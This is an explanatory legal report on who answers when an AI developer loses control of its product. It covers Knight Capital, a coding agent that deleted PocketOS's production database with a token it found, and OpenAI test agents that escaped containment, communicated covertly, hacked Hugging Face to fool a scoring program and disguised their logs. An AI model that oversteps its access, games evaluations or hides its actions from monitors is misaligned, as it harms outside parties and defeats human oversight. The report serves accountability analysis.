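# Corporate liquidation and accountability when an AI developer loses control of its own product

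## Who answers for a company's AI system in law

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system acts outside what the company authorised and the company does not notice or cannot promptly stop it. The risk has grown with AI agents, which act through software tools, often in many steps without a human approving each one. An agent may log in to accounts, write and run code, move data and spend money. Often one company, the developer, builds the underlying model and another, the deployer, puts the agent to use.

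No separate legal regime covers damage that an AI agent causes without being asked to. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's overview, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Courts, regulators, shareholders and creditors use the same measures they use against any other company: damages, court orders, criminal charges, suits against directors and, in extreme cases, forced closure. As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have been forced to close because it lost control of a system, so much of the subject concerns what existing law would permit.

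### An AI system is property

In law, an AI system is property. Legal persons, who can hold rights and owe duties, include human beings and companies but not software, animals or machines. Nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, so a claim has to be brought against a company or human being behind it. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) reaches the same conclusion about robots, as American judges had much earlier. In a 1984 case cited in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a federal appeals court wrote that "robots cannot be sued, but they can cause devastating damage" when explaining why a distributor of automatic baseball-pitching machines had twice been sued.

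Some US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. A 2022 section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", while corporations keep theirs. North Dakota and Utah followed, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) in The Regulatory Review. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI from its statutory definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's entry for *HB 849* (2025). One motive is to prevent blame-shifting, and the sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from pushing "accidents onto the AI".

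These bans change little for anyone injured today, because the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes this point in arguing that the bans are premature. The bans would matter more if a legislature adopted a proposal that Mukherjee and Chang describe, under which an advanced AI system would become a legal person with compulsory insurance and its makers would be liable only for egregious conduct. A victim would then have a claim against an AI system whose only asset might be an insurance policy.

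Companies have tried the argument without any such statute. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the case and reports no case in which such a defence succeeded. California has nonetheless barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, a rule in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

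Business groups objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how a system behaved. The enacted text, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under it, a company cannot plead that the AI caused the harm on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, which in many cases will be the same defense in substance.

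### The company and the people behind it

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name, and under American law it can be convicted of crimes, a principle the Supreme Court accepted in 1909. Its shareholders own it and elect directors, who supervise the business and make the largest decisions. The directors appoint officers, such as the chief executive, to run it from day to day. One founder may be a shareholder, director and officer at once, but the law attaches different duties and risks to each role.

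Limited liability means that if a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders lose at most what they invested. Suppose a developer has $50 million and a court awards victims $400 million. The shares become worthless and the victims receive $350 million less than they were awarded, but the shareholders do not have to pay the difference. A parent company has the same protection as a human investor, so a group of companies can place a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets.

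Courts sometimes set limited liability aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary by state. Judges commonly look for owners who treated the company's money as their own, ignored its separate existence, left it without realistic funds for its business or used it to commit fraud, and they usually want to see several of these together. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi operator had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs hit a pedestrian, and New York's highest court held that the company's thin funding did not by itself make the operator personally liable.

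Limited liability has never protected people from responsibility for their own wrongdoing. An officer who commits or directs a wrong is liable for it alongside the company, whether or not he owns shares. Florida's attorney general relied on this kind of liability when he sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A claimant can likewise sue a parent company for the parent's own conduct without piercing the corporate veil. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued both OpenAI Group PBC, the operating business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

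### Four routes to civil liability

People who have no contract with the company rely mainly on tort law, which requires one person to compensate another for a wrongful injury. In the United States, each state has its own version.

**Negligence** is the failure to take reasonable care. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable harm. This is the easiest claim to bring against the maker of an agent that nobody instructed, because it requires no proof that anyone meant the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) includes an example in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The claim there concerns the containment, and the model's "intentions" are irrelevant.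 In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Mukherjee and Chang are less confident, arguing that when an agent devises its own plan, the damage is too far removed from the human choice to be foreseeable, which leaves an "accountability chasm". Their argument is strongest for novel behaviour, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and seldom require that anyone foresaw the exact sequence of events. Developers' own warnings also count against them. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general notes OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A claimant does not always have to explain what happened inside the model, either. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior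 gives the example that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software.

In a negligence claim, it is hard to decide what a careful developer would have done. Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that standards of practice are still forming, and that leaders of AI companies have recently said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. If those leaders are right, a developer could take every reasonable precaution, still cause serious damage and owe nothing in negligence, unless a court found it careless to run the system at all.

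**Product liability** makes sellers liable for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. It is easier to apply to a machine that contains software than to software alone, which many American courts have declined to call a product. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her while pulling over. Its software had misclassified the collision and triggered the wrong manoeuvre, which looks very much like a design defect. The law on pure software may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let a product claim over a chatbot go forward, and a new EU directive makes claims over defective commercial AI software easier from December 2026. An agent that escapes during testing is a further difficulty, because the developer may never have sold the model to anyone. According to Dickinson Wright, an internal-only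 research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack.

**Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities** makes the defendant pay even if it took all due care. The traditional examples are storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. This route would be the simplest for a claimant, and developers' statements that safeguards may fail suggest that care can reduce the risk only so far. But courts seldom classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend this liability to AI makers, at least while they regard AI as socially useful.

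**Vicarious liability** makes an employer answer for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. It fits software poorly because a legal agent must be a person who agrees to act for another, and a program cannot agree to anything, even if the industry calls it an agent. Mukherjee and Chang see a gap in liability here. Dickinson Wright draws the opposite conclusion from the same rule, arguing that if the program is only an instrument, its acts are those of the company using it, and the company cannot defend itself by saying the program disobeyed. This second reading is better supported for a chatbot that misquotes a fare, but it does not supply the state of mind that some claims require. For example, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives a civil claim to anyone who loses at least $5,000 through unauthorised access to a computer, but the access must be intentional. Vicarious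 liability still applies to the people involved, so if an engineer set up the test carelessly, the employer answers for the engineer.

### When a company ends or cannot pay

Dissolution, liquidation, receivership and reorganisation are easy to confuse. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, by its owners' choice or by court order, and can happen even if the company is solvent. Liquidation turns the company's assets into money for its creditors. In a receivership, a court puts an outsider in charge of the company or its property, often to stop misconduct or preserve assets, and the company may survive. Reorganisation, in the United States usually under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, keeps the company in business under court supervision while it renegotiates its debts or sells itself.

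None of the four necessarily switches off a model. A trained model is an asset, and a liquidator's job is ordinarily to sell it.

In an American bankruptcy, creditors stand in a fixed order:

1. Secured creditors, such as a bank with a claim on the company's chips, take the value of that collateral.
2. Administrative claims cover the cost of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers and suppliers who keep the business running.
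3. Priority claims include many taxes and, up to a cap, recent wages.
4. Unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. Most suppliers belong here, and so do people whom the company has injured.
5. Shareholders receive whatever is left, usually nothing.

Suppose a failed developer's assets sell for $100 million. After $40 million goes to its secured lender, $10 million to bankruptcy costs, and $5 million to taxes and wages, $45 million is left to cover $450 million in unsecured claims. Unsecured creditors get ten cents on the dollar, so victims, who hold $300 million of those claims, receive $30 million. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, government fines and punitive damages generally rank behind ordinary unsecured claims, so a large penalty does not reduce the victims' share. A bankruptcy filing also halts most private lawsuits against the company, though a government can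 usually continue a case to enforce public-safety law.

### What "rogue" can mean

Commentators and companies use "rogue" for events with different legal consequences. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Brinsa objects that the word makes software sound like a disobedient employee. He reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

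If the system harms outsiders, they can use the tort routes above, and public authorities may step in on their behalf.

When an AI system harms the company that runs it, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of the small software firm PocketOS, the dispute is mostly about contract. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that receives an order for ten chairs and buys one chair a thousand times. The customer might allege gross negligence to get past the contract's cap on damages. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can bind the customer, but it doesn't limit the rights of an outsider who never signed it.

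Most legal remedies depend on a defendant who can still act, so they are poorly suited to a system that has escaped everyone's control. A judge can order a company to shut a system down and punish disobedience as contempt, but not if the company can no longer comply. The company that let the system loose could still be sued for damages, though damages would not stop the system. If the system had no identifiable owner, or the company were run by AI, it would not be obvious whom to sue.

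One incident may fit more than one description. For example, California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached outside systems and also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

### Who can act

Several claimants, each with different powers, can sue over the same event. California's attorney general, for example, wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it surrender profits from the practices he is challenging, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks restitution and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. The table sets out the position in the United States.

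| Who acts | Against whom | What they can ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Developer, deployer, sometimes an individual | Damages; an injunction against further harm | Proving carelessness or a defect; the company's ability to pay |
| Shareholders | Directors and officers, on the company's behalf; the company itself if it misled investors | Damages, which go to the company in a suit on its behalf; access to its records | Proving a breach of duty or a deception; last place in insolvency |
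| Creditors | The company | Payment; seizure of collateral; a bankruptcy petition, usually by at least three together; a trustee or receiver | Their rank in the order of payment; the halt on claims once bankruptcy begins |
| Regulators, such as the FTC | The company, sometimes its officers | Orders to change practices; fines where a statute allows them; in some cases deletion of a model | Powers limited to what the legislature has granted |
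| State attorneys general | The company, sometimes its officers | Injunctions, restitution, surrender of profits, civil penalties; dissolution of a company chartered in their state | Persuading a judge that the remedy fits the violation |
| Prosecutors | The company and individuals | Fines, restitution and probation; prison for individuals only | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind |

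## When the loss falls on the company itself: Knight Capital and PocketOS

Sometimes the main victim of an automated system is the business that runs it. In 2012 the stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of one of its own programs. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software firm that had bought the agent from another company. Unlike Knight, which had no outside supplier to blame, PocketOS had three possible defendants, but under the standard contracts in its industry they would owe very little.

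### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges began making trades that no customer had asked for, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. The program was conventional software, not AI, and did what its code specified, but it still did things the company had not authorised, faster than staff could work out why.

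The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, traced the failure to a faulty update. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, published in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones for different trading venues. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

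In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old feature's on-switch to activate it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned Power Peg back on, and without its counter it kept sending orders long after it had filled the original orders. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

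Knight had warnings before trading opened that morning. Between about 8:01 and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. While the system was still trading, engineers tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

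The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In a smaller accident in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

A human trader placing bad orders by hand could hardly have done this much damage in 45 minutes. The program traded too fast for a person watching a screen to be the main safeguard, so Knight needed a control that would stop the orders automatically. The same applies to AI agents, and engineers may also find no single faulty line of code to remove.

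### Who paid for Knight's mistake

Most of the traders on the other side kept their gains, because the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The loss left Knight short of the capital that a broker must hold, and it needed new money within days. On 6 August a group of investors, including the rival trading firm Getco, put in $400 million in return for preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Knight's stock had closed above $10 the day before the failure.

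Conversion would give the rescuers nearly three-quarters of the company, so a shareholder who had owned 10% of Knight would be left with less than 3%. Knight avoided bankruptcy, but that December it agreed to merge with Getco. Its shareholders were offered either $3.75 a share in cash or stock in the combined company. The two companies became KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013, eleven months after the failure.

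In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. KCG owned Knight by then, so much of the penalty fell on people who had invested after the accident.

The SEC could fine Knight even though the company had lost its own money, because a 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to control the risks, including the risk to their own finances. A broker's failure can spread to others, and Knight's trades had already moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

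Knight had almost nobody to recover its loss from. A technician could not have repaid $460 million, and no outside supplier had caused the fault. A shareholder suit against the directors could bring in only what they or their insurers could pay, which is seldom close to a loss of this size.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent sold by Anysphere. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

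The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, that would allow this, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the company's live data, and the agent deleted it with one command in nine seconds.

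Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete data. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

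When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a language model asked to explain its own behaviour generates a plausible account that may not match what led to the action. One of the listed rules forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but a defendant would point out that the agent deleted the data without using git. The log of the agent's actions would be more useful in court.

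Railway's chief executive replied to Crane online that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway later recovered the database, according to its published response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company said it keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. It also disputed one of Crane's complaints, saying that customers could already create tokens with narrower permissions, but conceded that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

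Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. In a larger concession, Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* comments that Railway appears to admit some responsibility. The change would be of limited help to PocketOS, because American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness. PocketOS could still use other evidence of how the old system worked.

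### Whom PocketOS could sue

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Because the data was recovered, any claim is much smaller and would mostly cover lost working time, compensation for customers and damage to the firm's reputation. Vendors' contracts commonly exclude such losses.

**Cursor** is the most obvious defendant because it supplied the agent. Cursor's *Terms of Service* state that a customer who lets the agent run code without approving each step assumes all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". Crane does not say whether he had turned the feature on, which could determine whether these terms protect Cursor.

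Even if he had not, the terms exclude "indirect, incidental, special, consequential or punitive damages", expressly including lost profits. They limit all other damages to what the customer paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is more. These limits apply to negligence as well as breach of contract. A firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. It would also have to sue alone, in Texas, within one year for a federal claim and two for a state claim.

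ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service*, an entry in an archive that tracks such documents, records the same text in September and October 2026. A claim over the April deletion would depend on the version that applied then. Cursor had already made users responsible in June 2025 for the risks of relying on its suggestions, according to Schneider's (2025) *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*. A business customer with a separately signed master agreement would have to check that agreement instead.

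PocketOS might avoid the cap by arguing that Cursor misled it. Crane says Cursor promised in its documentation that "Destructive Guardrails" could stop an agent from damaging live systems. Texas's main consumer-protection statute covers smaller businesses as well as individuals and makes it hard for sellers to get them to waive their rights. PocketOS would have to persuade a court that the statute applied to its purchase, that the promise was false, and that PocketOS had relied on it. This approach looks better than an ordinary negligence claim, where the cap would apply even if PocketOS won.

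Anthropic developed Claude, but if PocketOS used the model only through Cursor, it probably had no contract with Anthropic for that use. Anthropic's contract would be with Cursor. ConductAtlas quotes terms for Anthropic's business customers that exclude liability for lost data and profits and limit damages to 12 months' fees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose. These terms would apply if Cursor paid PocketOS and then tried to recover the money from Anthropic.

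PocketOS was not a party to that contract, so the contract's cap would not limit a suit against Anthropic. But under the economic loss rule, most states restrict negligence claims for financial harm that involves no injury or property damage, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. Anthropic could also argue that Cursor decided what the agent could do and that Railway's system accepted the command, which would make it hard for PocketOS to show that a defect in the model caused the loss.

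Railway would be a better target for a claim about the missing delay. Its ordinary terms cap damages. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), which PocketOS may or may not have signed, is more detailed. It makes customers responsible for their own backups, rules out compensation for the "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data", and limits other damages to the fees of the previous 12 months.

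Those limits do not protect Railway against claims for "fraud, willful misconduct, or gross negligence". California law governs the agreement, and it defines gross negligence as a complete lack of care or an extreme departure from what a careful company would do. Railway let software delete a customer's data instantly but gave a person 48 hours to undo the same action, which looks careless. But Railway also offered narrower tokens and kept offsite backups, so a court could easily decide that this was ordinary negligence, which the cap covers.

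All three could also blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. In most states a jury can reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If PocketOS proved a direct loss of $100,000 and the jury put 40% of the blame on it, it would be entitled to $60,000 before any cap. Under the cap in the $200-a-month example, Cursor would still owe only $1,200.

### Owners, customers and their insurers

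A customer has some advantages over a company harmed by its own software, but they are mostly small. It can cancel the contract and sometimes get part of its fees back. Railway's enterprise agreement provides credits when its service is unavailable too often, starting at 10% of the monthly fee and rising to 100% if availability falls below 95%. These credits are the customer's only remedy for such outages under the agreement. They may give a vendor a reason to keep its service running, but they are unrelated to the customer's losses from an outage.

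PocketOS may also face claims from the rental firms, which bought their service from it and would ordinarily sue it for their losses. If its contracts with them limit its liability, the rental firms bear most of the loss, although they never chose the coding agent and may not have known that PocketOS used one. Otherwise, PocketOS could owe them far more than it can recover from its own suppliers.

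An AI developer whose agent damages the developer's own systems is in much the same position as Knight. If the agents that allegedly broke into OpenAI's internal systems had destroyed data there, OpenAI could not have sued their developer to recover the cost, because OpenAI had developed them itself.

Insurance can cover part of the loss for both owners and customers. Cyber insurance often pays to restore data and replaces some of the income a business loses while its systems are down. But many policies were written to cover hacking, and an agent that uses a valid token may not count as an intruder. A business may need additional cover for accidental system failure, and that cover usually starts only after an outage has lasted several hours. Ordinary property insurance pays little or nothing for lost data. Technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover,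 could pay the rental firms' claims against PocketOS, unless the insurer had excluded harm caused by AI.

A loss like Knight's is harder to insure because policies of both kinds commonly exclude trading losses. Even when an insurer pays, the vendor may not bear the cost. The insurer can usually take over its customer's claim and sue the vendor, but it gets no more rights than the customer had, so a $1,200 cap on the claim also applies to the insurer.

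## The attack on Hugging Face and the civil suits against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. Unlike Knight and PocketOS, Hugging Face had neither built nor bought the software that harmed it. By the end of September, Hugging Face had not sued, but a non-profit law group and the state of Florida had each cited the attack in asking a court to restrain OpenAI.

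### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI gives its commercial models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet.

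It also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them often started looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

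Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 "workers", the parts of Hugging Face's live system that serve datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and copied users' private files, including one of 731 megabytes. The agents altered one private repository, but the change never reached the live product. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

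Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the breach to its agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misbehaving inside its network. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, they told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

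OpenAI stopped the test that day and made the incident public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of internal research models that included the main attacker, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

A negligence claim would depend heavily on the two months before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May. Agents in training had started leaving one another notes in a shared software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, which an internal team noticed. On the same day, other agents used Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed online, though OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

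On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents had improvised a message board and were using the shared service to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage, and on 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the supplier. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

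Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. It adds that its incident response leaders did not yet understand how important the message board was.

OpenAI's report would be strong evidence against the company, because courts generally admit a party's own statements when the other side offers them. METR's report would be less helpful in showing what staff knew. OpenAI asked METR to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded the company's own investigation from the review. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, when editing the report, it considered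 the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The logs are also less reliable than usual because the agents experimented with disguising their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they had succeeded in at least one place. METR found only small-scale tampering, so the overall account is probably sound. But a court deciding what a particular agent did might want records that the agents could not alter.

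### Similar incidents

OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing code, in May. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them separately got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the National Law Review (2026), OpenAI's agents also launched more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In court, these incidents are mainly useful for showing that an attack like the one in July could happen again.

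### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to CNBC, the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST wants a judge to bar OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, including through its AI agents.

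The suit combines two California laws. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) prohibits knowingly entering a computer without permission, or causing someone else to do so. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can bring a civil claim under it, and LASST is neither. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over "unlawful" or "unfair" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so LASST can base its own claim on a CDAFA violation.

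The unlawful-practice claim requires LASST to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST's lawyers offer two ways to prove this in their complaint, quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). They allege that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

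METR's findings give some support to the allegation about the agents. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined in anyway. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the CDAFA can apply even if an intruder intends no damage. However, software has no state of mind in law. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its human staff know, so LASST would need a judge to extend that rule to programs.

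The allegation about employees avoids this difficulty but needs better evidence. LASST would have to show that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were entering outsiders' computers, or deliberately avoided finding out, but not that anyone knew the access was illegal. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and taking deliberate steps not to confirm it. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were moving around OpenAI's own network. But their colleagues investigated and repaired the damage eight days later, which people trying to avoid the truth would not usually do.

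The events of 26 May might help LASST more, because an internal team saw forbidden internet access on about the same day that agents used the exposed Hugging Face tokens. LASST's claim would be much stronger if internal messages showed that the team knew about the tokens. The evidence published so far makes OpenAI look careless, but carelessness does not violate the CDAFA.

**The unfair-practice claim** looks like LASST's better claim, and it does not require proof of knowledge. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and contrasts this with an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but many weigh its harm against its usefulness. OpenAI can argue that it needs these tests to find out how dangerous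 a model is before releasing it. LASST can reply that OpenAI could have run the same tests with closer monitoring, and could have stopped them on 27 June.

The court may decide standing, the right to bring the case, before it decides either claim. Since 2004, a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack.

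The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. It allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time helping members respond to the insurer's policy. However, time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI will probably argue that responding to incidents like this is LASST's ordinary work, so LASST needs records of what it did because of the attack and what it would otherwise have done.

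Public prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything themselves, and only they can seek civil penalties under it.

### Why LASST wants an injunction

A private party cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law. It can get an injunction, or restitution of money the defendant took from it, but OpenAI took no money from LASST.

An injunction also suits LASST's purpose better. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he wants OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. Even if LASST could recover the cost of its staff's time, the sum would be too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size, whereas disobeying an injunction is contempt of court.

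The order that LASST requests may still achieve little. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, which is close to the wording of the CDAFA. If a judge granted it and another group of agents escaped without anyone at OpenAI noticing, OpenAI could say that it had not acted knowingly and so had not disobeyed the order. An order about the tests themselves would be easier to enforce, such as one requiring OpenAI to monitor every hacking test live and stop it as soon as an agent reaches the internet.

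LASST also has to persuade the judge that the danger continues, so its complaint includes the attacks on RubyGems and Australian government sites. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it has taken a series of steps since July. It also points out that it has slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps could be a good defence against an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm. But OpenAI took them voluntarily and could reverse them, and courts are often unwilling to dismiss a case because of such steps alone.

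### What AB 316 changes

LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the PocketOS case, several companies could blame one another. OpenAI built the models, turned them into agents and gave them their tasks, so it has fewer others to blame.

The table shows how AB 316 would affect the arguments that OpenAI might make.

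| OpenAI's argument | Allowed under AB 316? | Strength on the facts of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents decided to attack by themselves, so OpenAI is not responsible | No | Irrelevant; OpenAI has to defend its own decisions |
| Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack | Yes | Strong against the CDAFA claim, which requires knowledge |
| Nobody could have foreseen an attack on an outside company | Yes | Weaker because of the warnings in May, June and July |
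| Others share the fault | Yes | Plausible, because users had left Hugging Face credentials exposed online and the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software; it could reduce damages but would not rule out an injunction |

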